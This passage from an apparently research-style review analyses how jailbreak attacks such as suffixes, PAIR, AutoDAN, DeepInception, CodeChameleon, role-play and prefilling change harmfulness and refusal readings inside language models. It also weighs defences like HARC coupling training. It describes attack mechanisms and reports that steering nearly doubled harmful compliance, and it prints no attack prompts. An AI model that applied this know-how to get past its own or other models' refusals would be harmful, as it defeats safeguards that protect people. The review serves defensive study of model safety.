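Kirch and colleagues also claim that the relevant features are partly nonlinear. A linear probe looks for one direction, while their nonlinear probes were small neural networks that can respond to combinations of directions. The two kinds were about equally good at predicting success, but they differed when the researchers used them to steer. With a linear probe, the researchers added the same vector at every token. With a nonlinear one, they adjusted each token's activation by gradient descent until the probe predicted the outcome they wanted:

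new activation = old activation − η × (gradient of the probe's error)

Here η sets the size of each step. On 100 plain harmful requests, steering with the nonlinear probes changed compliance more in both directions, with a similar drop in general knowledge scores. When used to increase compliance, it nearly doubled the models' usual rate of harmful answers.

This shows that the nonlinear probes found something that affects behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the features are nonlinear, because the nonlinear method also tailors each change to the activation, which adding a fixed vector can't do. The linear method might also have steered better with a difference-in-means vector than with the probe's weights. The researchers acknowledge that there could be a universal feature that their probes can't detect.

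The two studies also make different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compare a request with and without a jailbreak, so their vectors capture what the jailbreak changes. Kirch and colleagues compare jailbreak attempts that succeed with attempts that fail. All the attacks may weaken refusal, even if the features that determine whether an attempt weakens it enough to succeed differ from one attack to another.

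### Seven attacks followed through the answer

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues tried to connect activations with the attention heads that produce them, and tracked both through the whole answer. They tested seven attacks on three Llama and two Vicuna models.

They trained probes to separate 200 harmful AdvBench requests from safe versions that GPT-4 had written. They then used the probes' directions to pick one word typical of agreement, such as "Sure", and one typical of refusal, such as "Sorry". They scored each attention head by how much more it promoted the refusal word than the agreement word. In Llama-2-7B, a head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement.

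The table shows how active these two heads were under each attack. The researchers scaled the refusal head's activity to 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head's to 1 on safe ones. With this scaling, their measure of an attack's overall effect, shown in the last column, is the agreement figure minus the refusal figure.

| Prompt, Llama-2-7B | Refusal head | Agreement head | Difference |
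|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 | −1.02 |
| AutoDAN (evolved template) | 0.76 | 0.02 | −0.74 |
| GPTFuzz (evolved template) | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| Optimized suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted request in code) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ReNeLLM (request nested in another task) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
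| Safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

He et al. report that every attack suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head. Their table doesn't support this. Suffixes and PAIR left the refusal head as active as a plain harmful request did, and the two evolved templates barely raised the agreement head's activity. The averages may include failed attempts, which would matter because suffixes succeeded on only 24% of requests in this model and PAIR on 30%.

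If the figures do describe successful attacks, suffixes and PAIR come closest to literally competing objectives, because the model has strong signals for refusing and agreeing at the same time. This would also explain how PAIR could succeed in *HARC* despite a high refusal reading. But the suffix result conflicts with Arditi and colleagues' finding that, in Qwen 1.8B, a suffix made the heads that contribute most to refusal much less active.

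The same attack could also affect related models differently. Vicuna 7B is a fine-tuned version of Llama, and He and colleagues found the same two heads in it. But ReNeLLM left Vicuna's refusal head fully active, at 1.00, compared with 0.38 in Llama-2-7B.

He and colleagues interpret the probes' output as the model's perception of harm. They report that the probes classify most attacks as safe in the first ten or so layers, and that in the last layers they still classify ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception as safe but classify PAIR and AutoDAN as harmful. The early result is weak because the probes became reliable only at about the tenth layer. The late result may reflect refusal more than harmfulness, because two of the three kinds of probe had directions that translated into words such as "Sure" and "cannot".

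The researchers also found that the more an attack shifted the two heads, the safer the probe scored its prompts, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Some of this correlation follows from the method, because the probe's direction determined the two words, and the researchers used those words to select the heads.

Analysis of whole answers shows that in some successful attacks, the model refused first and then answered the request anyway, which a single reading before the answer would miss. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few words, then faded, and the model began to help. In the DeepInception example, the refusal head was never strongly active. These traces follow only one prompt per attack, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

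### What the attacks have in common

The idea of a common mechanism predates most of these measurements. According to He and colleagues, a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues and work by Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks shift activations from the region of harmful requests towards that of safe ones. That shift could reflect a loss of the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both.

The next table combines these results with those for the individual attacks. It shows only the usual pattern, because the readings come from different models and methods.

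| Attack | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading | When refusal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | Mostly high | Low in most studies | At the template markers |
| Persuasion and rewriting | High or negative, depending on the model | Low in some studies, high in others | Before the answer, or after it starts |
| Role-play and personas | Mostly high | Low | At the start of the assistant's turn |
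| Prefilled answers | Unchanged | Unchanged | After the attacker's words |
| Code and word puzzles | Low | Low | Before the answer, though harm may register later |
| Languages with little training data | Weakest in the rarest languages | Low | Before the answer |

Not all jailbreaks lower the refusal reading taken before the answer, since prefilling can't change it. Attacks that change the prompt most often lower that reading, but their effects on the harmfulness reading vary a great deal. So these attacks are most alike close to the point where the model starts to answer, and least alike in how they affect the model's interpretation of the request. This may be why Ball and colleagues could counter many attacks with one vector, while Kirch and colleagues couldn't predict whether new attacks would succeed.

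Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in models that take images as well as text. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, they used one dataset to compute the direction from the average activation on refused requests to the average on successful jailbreaks. They then measured how far adding an image moved activations along this direction in three kinds of attack. In each kind, activations moved further for successful jailbreaks than for refused requests, and hardly moved for harmless inputs.

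Harmful requests that the model answered also remained distinct from harmless ones, which suggests that it still represented them as harmful. The direction points from refusals to compliance, so any successful attack should produce some movement along it. It is more informative that the direction transferred to kinds of attack that weren't used to derive it.

None of these studies shows whether jailbreaks share a cause or only a loss of refusal. One could test this by removing the refusal direction from each of Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors and repeating the steering test. If what remains of one attack's vector still stopped other attacks, the attacks would share something besides the drop in refusal. If it did nothing, the transfer would show only that a model that has stopped refusing can be pushed back into refusing.

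## Whether these readings can identify the cause of a jailbreak

To get from a pair of readings to one of the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed, one has to assume four things:

1. The harmfulness reading measures whether the model recognises harm.
2. Refusal depends on that recognition.
3. High harmfulness with low refusal shows that another objective won.
4. Low harmfulness shows mismatched generalization.

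The first guess went from causes to readings, while the last two go from readings to causes. Reasoning in that direction is safe only if nothing else produces the same readings.

### Harm or familiar phrasing

Researchers often build a harm probe from AdvBench's harmful requests and Alpaca's everyday instructions, but violent words alone might separate those two collections. Kwon tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with XSTest, which contains unsafe questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The harmless questions averaged 0.21, and 12% of them scored above 0.5, the threshold for calling a prompt harmful. The unsafe questions averaged 0.49, and the AUC for separating the two groups was 0.79.

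A probe that detected only alarming words would have given high scores to both the unsafe and the harmless questions in XSTest. But the same probe averaged 0.97 on AdvBench's requests and 0.48 less on XSTest's unsafe questions, while the gap between XSTest's unsafe and harmless questions was only 0.28. Kwon attributes the larger drop to phrasing. A new probe, trained with a second source of harmful prompts added, caught more of the unsafe questions but also flagged 64% of the harmless ones.

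Kwon notes that this bias cancels out when both groups come from the same collection, as when comparing the AdvBench requests a model refused with those it answered. It doesn't cancel out when a jailbreak rewrites the request. If the score then falls, the model may have stopped recognising the harm, or the wording may just look less like AdvBench.

In a further test, Kwon sorted prompts into groups of 120 by whether they were harmful and whether they contained words from a list of alarming terms. Kwon fixed the list before looking at any results.

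| Prompts | Refused | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words (AdvBench) | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without alarming words (AdvBench) | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words (XSTest) | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without alarming words (Alpaca) | 8% | 0.035 |

Kwon concludes that the harm reading doesn't depend on keywords. The first two rows support this, but the reading could still depend on which collection the prompts came from. The probe was trained on AdvBench, so it would also score both rows highly if it were detecting AdvBench's style.

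The evidence for the harmfulness direction is stronger than the evidence for this probe, because steering along the direction changed models' answers about whether a request could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues showed this only for plain requests. Hewitt found that a single vector can steer towards a different task at each of four strengths, so the label "harmfulness" may not hold outside the conditions Zhao and colleagues tested. The reading probably measures something like recognition of harm in plain requests, but this is mostly an assumption for requests that a jailbreak has rewritten.

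### How far refusal depends on recognition

If refusal didn't depend on recognising harm, a prompt could produce a high harmfulness reading and a low refusal reading without anything having broken or overpowered a link between the two.

Models' behaviour suggests that refusal depends largely on harm and only slightly on alarming words. In Kwon's test, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all of the harmful requests, with or without alarming words, so the test couldn't show whether such words increase refusals. Kwon repeated it on SmolLM2, which refuses less. That model refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of those without, and 12% of the harmless questions that sound alarming.

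An earlier version of Kwon's analysis concluded that refusal relies on a feature separate from harm, because on XSTest the directions for harmful content and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in the deep layers. Kwon later withdrew the claim because most of the mismatches between harm and refusal in XSTest are refusals of harmless questions, so the "refusal" direction had partly captured alarming vocabulary. Low similarities call for caution in general, since the angle between two directions depends on which mismatches are in the data used to compute them.

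Steering tests the dependence more directly, and the results are partial. Steering with Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction caused refusals much more reliably in Llama 3 than in Llama 2 and Qwen2. In Kwon's prefilling experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the harm direction only during the answer made the model refuse 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Adding it at every token, including the request, raised these figures to 58% and 40%. Adding a larger amount during the answer restored 74% of the refusals on harmful requests but made the model refuse 28% of harmless ones, and doubling the original amount made the output incoherent.

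Kwon treats the refusals of harmless requests as a reason not to use steering as a defence. We would expect these refusals if refusal depends on the model recognising harm, because adding the direction to a harmless request should make the model recognise it as harmful. But they would also occur if the direction itself contained some refusal, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

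If refusal depends only partly on harmfulness, a high harmfulness reading with a low refusal reading is weaker evidence about why a jailbreak worked. Suppose the refusal reading equals 0.4 times the harmfulness reading plus a contribution from other cues, such as blunt wording, and the model refuses when the refusal reading is above 3. A plain request with a harmfulness reading of 5 and other cues worth 2 has a refusal reading of 2 + 2 = 4, so the model refuses. A politer version with the same harmfulness reading but other cues worth only 0.5 has a refusal reading of 2.5, so the model answers. Harmfulness is high and refusal is low in the second case, even though no competing objective has overridden refusal and the link between harmfulness and refusal has not changed.

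Some models may be close to this case. In Reblitz-Richardson's swaps, the harmfulness direction accounted for only part of the change in the refusal reading. Before attributing a dissociation to an attack, researchers would need to know how much refusal accompanies the same harmfulness reading without the attack.

### High harmfulness with low refusal

A low refusal reading is limited evidence of what caused a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless requests at the post-instruction tokens simply because the model accepts both. In that case, the refusal reading mostly reflects the jailbreak's success, and only the harmfulness reading adds information about why it worked.

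A high harmfulness reading makes it unlikely that the model missed the harm. But safety training may never have taught the model to refuse in that context, which is the rival explanation for jailbreaks that use role-play or moderately well-resourced languages. Zhao and colleagues mention a hypothesis that makes this explanation more plausible. It holds that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that later training mainly shapes the form of its responses. If so, a model would recognize harm in almost any context it understands but refuse only in contexts its safety data covers. This mismatched generalization would usually appear as a high harmfulness reading and a low refusal reading.

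The word "won" is a separate problem, because it suggests that a refusal signal was present and lost. In a prefilling attack the model may just be continuing the text, as Kwon's comparison with base models suggests. Kwon also cut the prefix's influence through the early MLPs while holding the other activations fixed. The probability of complying fell by 21 percentage points in the chat model and by 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 for matched controls. The probability of refusing rose by only 0.26 points, which is within the noise. If the prefix had been suppressing a refusal through the early MLPs, cutting its influence there should have made refusal more likely. But the test measures the model's predictions on fixed text, so it could miss a refusal that takes several words to build up.

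There is also some evidence that a model's recognition of harm competes with signals that favour compliance. Under Kwon's weaker prefix, the harm score still helped to predict which requests the model refused, even after Kwon corrected for length and alarming words. Kwon also describes an earlier study, JBShield, which found that models still recognise a toxic concept in jailbreak prompts and attributed their compliance to a competing "jailbreak concept" in the prompt. This can't explain prefilling, which adds nothing to the prompt, but it could explain role-play or suffixes. It would also fit He and colleagues' results for Llama 2, where suffixes and rewriting left both a refusal head and an agreement head fully active.

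Passive continuation is consistent with what Wei and colleagues proposed. They count fluent continuation among the competing objectives, and two objectives can compete during training, by pulling the weights in different directions, without two signals competing when the finished model reads a prompt. A reading could provide evidence that signals compete, but it can't show whether the objectives competed during training.

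### Low harmfulness

Pure mismatched generalization should produce a low harmfulness reading, but so can other things. Persuasive rewriting can turn the score negative in fluent English. A model that can't decode an input will also have a low reading. Even without any disguise, plain unsafe questions averaged about half of AdvBench's score in Kwon's XSTest result. An attacker with access to the weights can also optimise an input to change a reading, so a low reading may reflect that optimisation rather than anything about safety training.

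Persuasion might still count as mismatched generalization, since Wei and colleagues' examples include replacing a sensitive word with a synonym, such as "pilfer" for "steal". But including persuasion would make the category broader and so harder to test.

Their other examples include requests for unusual output formats such as JSON, and prompts that bury a request among many unrelated ones. In both, the harmful request can stay in plain English, so there's no obvious reason for the harmfulness reading to fall. Mismatched generalization, as they define it, can therefore come with a high or a low harmfulness reading.

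### Training the two readings to rise together

If the same readings fit several causes, changing the training may help tell them apart, as with role-play. If only the link from recognizing harm to refusing is missing, training that link should reduce successful attacks with little effect on how the model handles harmless requests.

Chua and colleagues trained models in roughly this way, using a method called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). They adjusted a small set of added weights, using harmful prompts paired with refusals and a collection of harmless conversations. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has four parts:

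- At the prompt, it penalises the model if a harmful request has a cosine similarity below 0.5 with the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, or below 0.5 with the refusal direction at the template marker. For a harmless request, it penalises any positive similarity.
- During the answer, it does the same with the activations averaged over the first 32 tokens, using the two directions for answers.
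- An ordinary text-prediction term trains the model to write a refusal to each harmful prompt.
- A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model. This part has ten times the weight of each of the others.

The researchers recomputed the directions every 200 steps because training changes the activations that define them. They applied the coupling to the two to four layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions were most distinct, which in Llama were layers 25 to 28.

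This loss penalizes each reading separately. If a harmful prompt has a similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness direction and 0.3 to the refusal direction, the penalties are 0 and 0.2. If the first similarity were only 0.2, its penalty would rise to 0.3, but the refusal penalty would still be 0.2. The loss therefore pushes the model equally hard towards refusal whether or not the model represents the prompt as harmful. It trains both readings to be high on the same prompts, in the hope that one will lead to the other.

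In the table, the attack score is an average over four attacks (two kinds of persuasive rewriting, nested fiction and CodeAttack), and the other columns give the percentage of harmless requests from two collections that each model refused.

| Model | Attack score, before → after | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
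| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

For the two smaller models, these are the 4.67-fold and 4.75-fold cuts in attack success that *HARC* lists among its contributions. Average scores on general ability hardly changed in any of the four models. Over-refusal mostly fell in the smaller models but rose in both larger ones, most of all on CoCoNot in Qwen-2.5-72B, where it increased fivefold. Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal in the larger models as close to the baseline, which understates that increase.

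"Attack success" is also an imprecise name for the measure. A language model judge rated each response from 1 to 5, and the score is the average rating minus 1, divided by 4. A score of 0.092 therefore doesn't mean that 9.2% of attacks worked. A rating of 2 covers a warning or some general information, so a model that answered every attack that way would score 0.25 without helping any attacker. The reductions in the score are large enough that this probably doesn't matter much for the overall result.

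### Coupling or ordinary refusal training

The loss also trains the model to write refusals, which might explain the gains without any coupling. The researchers added the parts one at a time to test this. The next table averages over three of the attacks, leaving out nested fiction, so its starting scores differ slightly from those above.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attack score | Llama, XSTest refusals | Qwen-2.5-7B, attack score | Qwen, XSTest refusals |
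|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal examples and KL penalty | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, with coupling at the prompt | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, with coupling in the answer | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| The same, with both couplings | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Refusal examples with the KL penalty account for about 70% of the total reduction in Llama and half of it in Qwen. Coupling then roughly halves what is left, and coupling at both positions also gives the lowest over-refusal. Coupling therefore seems to help, though less than the headline figures suggest.

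The table can't show whether pairing the two directions matters. Half of each coupling term pushes up the refusal reading on harmful prompts, which is refusal training applied to activations instead of words. Isolating the effect of the pairing would require training with the refusal half alone, or replacing the harmfulness direction with a random one. The researchers tried neither, and they also didn't train with coupling but without refusal examples.

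The choice of attacks makes the question harder to answer. DAN fits the idea of coupling best, because Llama's harmfulness reading picks up the harm in DAN prompts while its refusal reading stays low. After training, DAN prompts moved into the same region as plain harmful requests on both readings. But the behavioural results don't include DAN, so it's unclear whether the model also refused DAN prompts more often.

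PAIR, by contrast, left the untrained Llama with a negative harmfulness reading and a high refusal reading, so low refusal was not the obvious problem. Training on refusal examples alone lowered PAIR's score in Llama from 0.470 to 0.047, slightly below the 0.060 that the full method reached, so the drop is hard to attribute to coupling.

The full method lowered CodeAttack's score only slightly, from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. Refusal examples alone raised it to 0.455 and 0.505. Chua and colleagues attribute this resistance to the attack's activations being almost at right angles to both directions, which they say leaves the coupling loss with almost no gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights. This looks mistaken, because the gradient of a cosine similarity is largest when the two vectors are at right angles. The training data also included none of the CodeAttack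 test prompts, so those prompts produced no gradient. A simpler explanation is mismatched generalization, meaning that refusal learned from other requests didn't carry over to code. This attack is also the one with low readings on both directions, so here the first guess agrees with the training result.

The results for persuasion are harder to interpret. The full method brought the score for persuasive rewrites with PAP down to 0.010 in Llama, while the model refused fewer harmless questions than before. So the model could apparently use something in those prompts to refuse them, even if its harmfulness reading had been low. But the harmless questions came from XSTest, and they sound alarming without being especially persuasive. A model that had learned to refuse all persuasively phrased requests, including harmless ones, would do just as well in these tests.

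Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned the protected Llama model on harmful answers. About 160 examples undid the protection, roughly as many as for a model trained only on refusal examples. Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that changes more of the residual stream, gave partial protection up to about 400 examples. If coupling had strengthened the link from recognition to refusal, one might expect its protection to last longer than that of ordinary refusal training. The researchers didn't test attackers who know about the method and design prompts against it.

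### A diagnosis about training

The strongest defence of Wei and colleagues is that they were describing training, not activations. They trace both failures to "the level of data and training". Competing objectives are terms in what a developer optimises, and mismatched generalization is a difference between two sets of data. Readings describe the model that training produces. Two models with different training histories could have the same readings on the same jailbreak, so readings alone could neither confirm nor refute a claim about those histories.

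If, as this defence implies, almost any pair of readings is compatible with either cause, the diagnosis needs evidence about training. Wei and colleagues had little, because they couldn't inspect the safety data. They tested the diagnosis mainly by using it to design new attacks. The attacks worked, which makes the diagnosis useful, but it could still be wrong about why they succeed.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" does include one piece of evidence about training. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the paper's collection failed on it, including one that worked on 75% of the prompts with GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless control request inside the same role-play prompts. One would expect this if refusing competes with playing a character, though clumsy training could have the same effect.

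The ablations in *HARC* come closer to testing competing objectives, although the researchers didn't design them for that. Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks partly to InstructGPT's penalty on drifting away from the pretrained model. HARC has a similar penalty. When the researchers added it to the refusal examples, refusals of harmless XSTest questions fell from 23.9% to 6.5% in Llama and from 33.9% to 9.6% in Qwen, while attack scores rose from 0.180 to 0.233 in Llama and from 0.312 to 0.400 in Qwen. With the same data but a different objective, both models became more helpful and easier to jailbreak, as Wei and colleagues' explanation predicts.

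The ablation isn't a clean test, because the HARC penalty applies only to harmless prompts and keeps the model close to a finished chat model rather than a pretrained one. Each row in the ablation table also seems to come from a single training run. Adding the coupling terms improved both measures, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed, at least at the levels of safety these models had reached.

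A more direct experiment would vary the strength of the penalty, which the researchers didn't do. One could train the same model on the same data with several penalty strengths and take both readings on the same jailbreaks each time. If attack success rose steadily with the penalty while the harmfulness reading stayed high, that would be good evidence for competing objectives. If attack success hardly changed until the data included a new kind of prompt, the gap in the data would be the better explanation, regardless of the readings.
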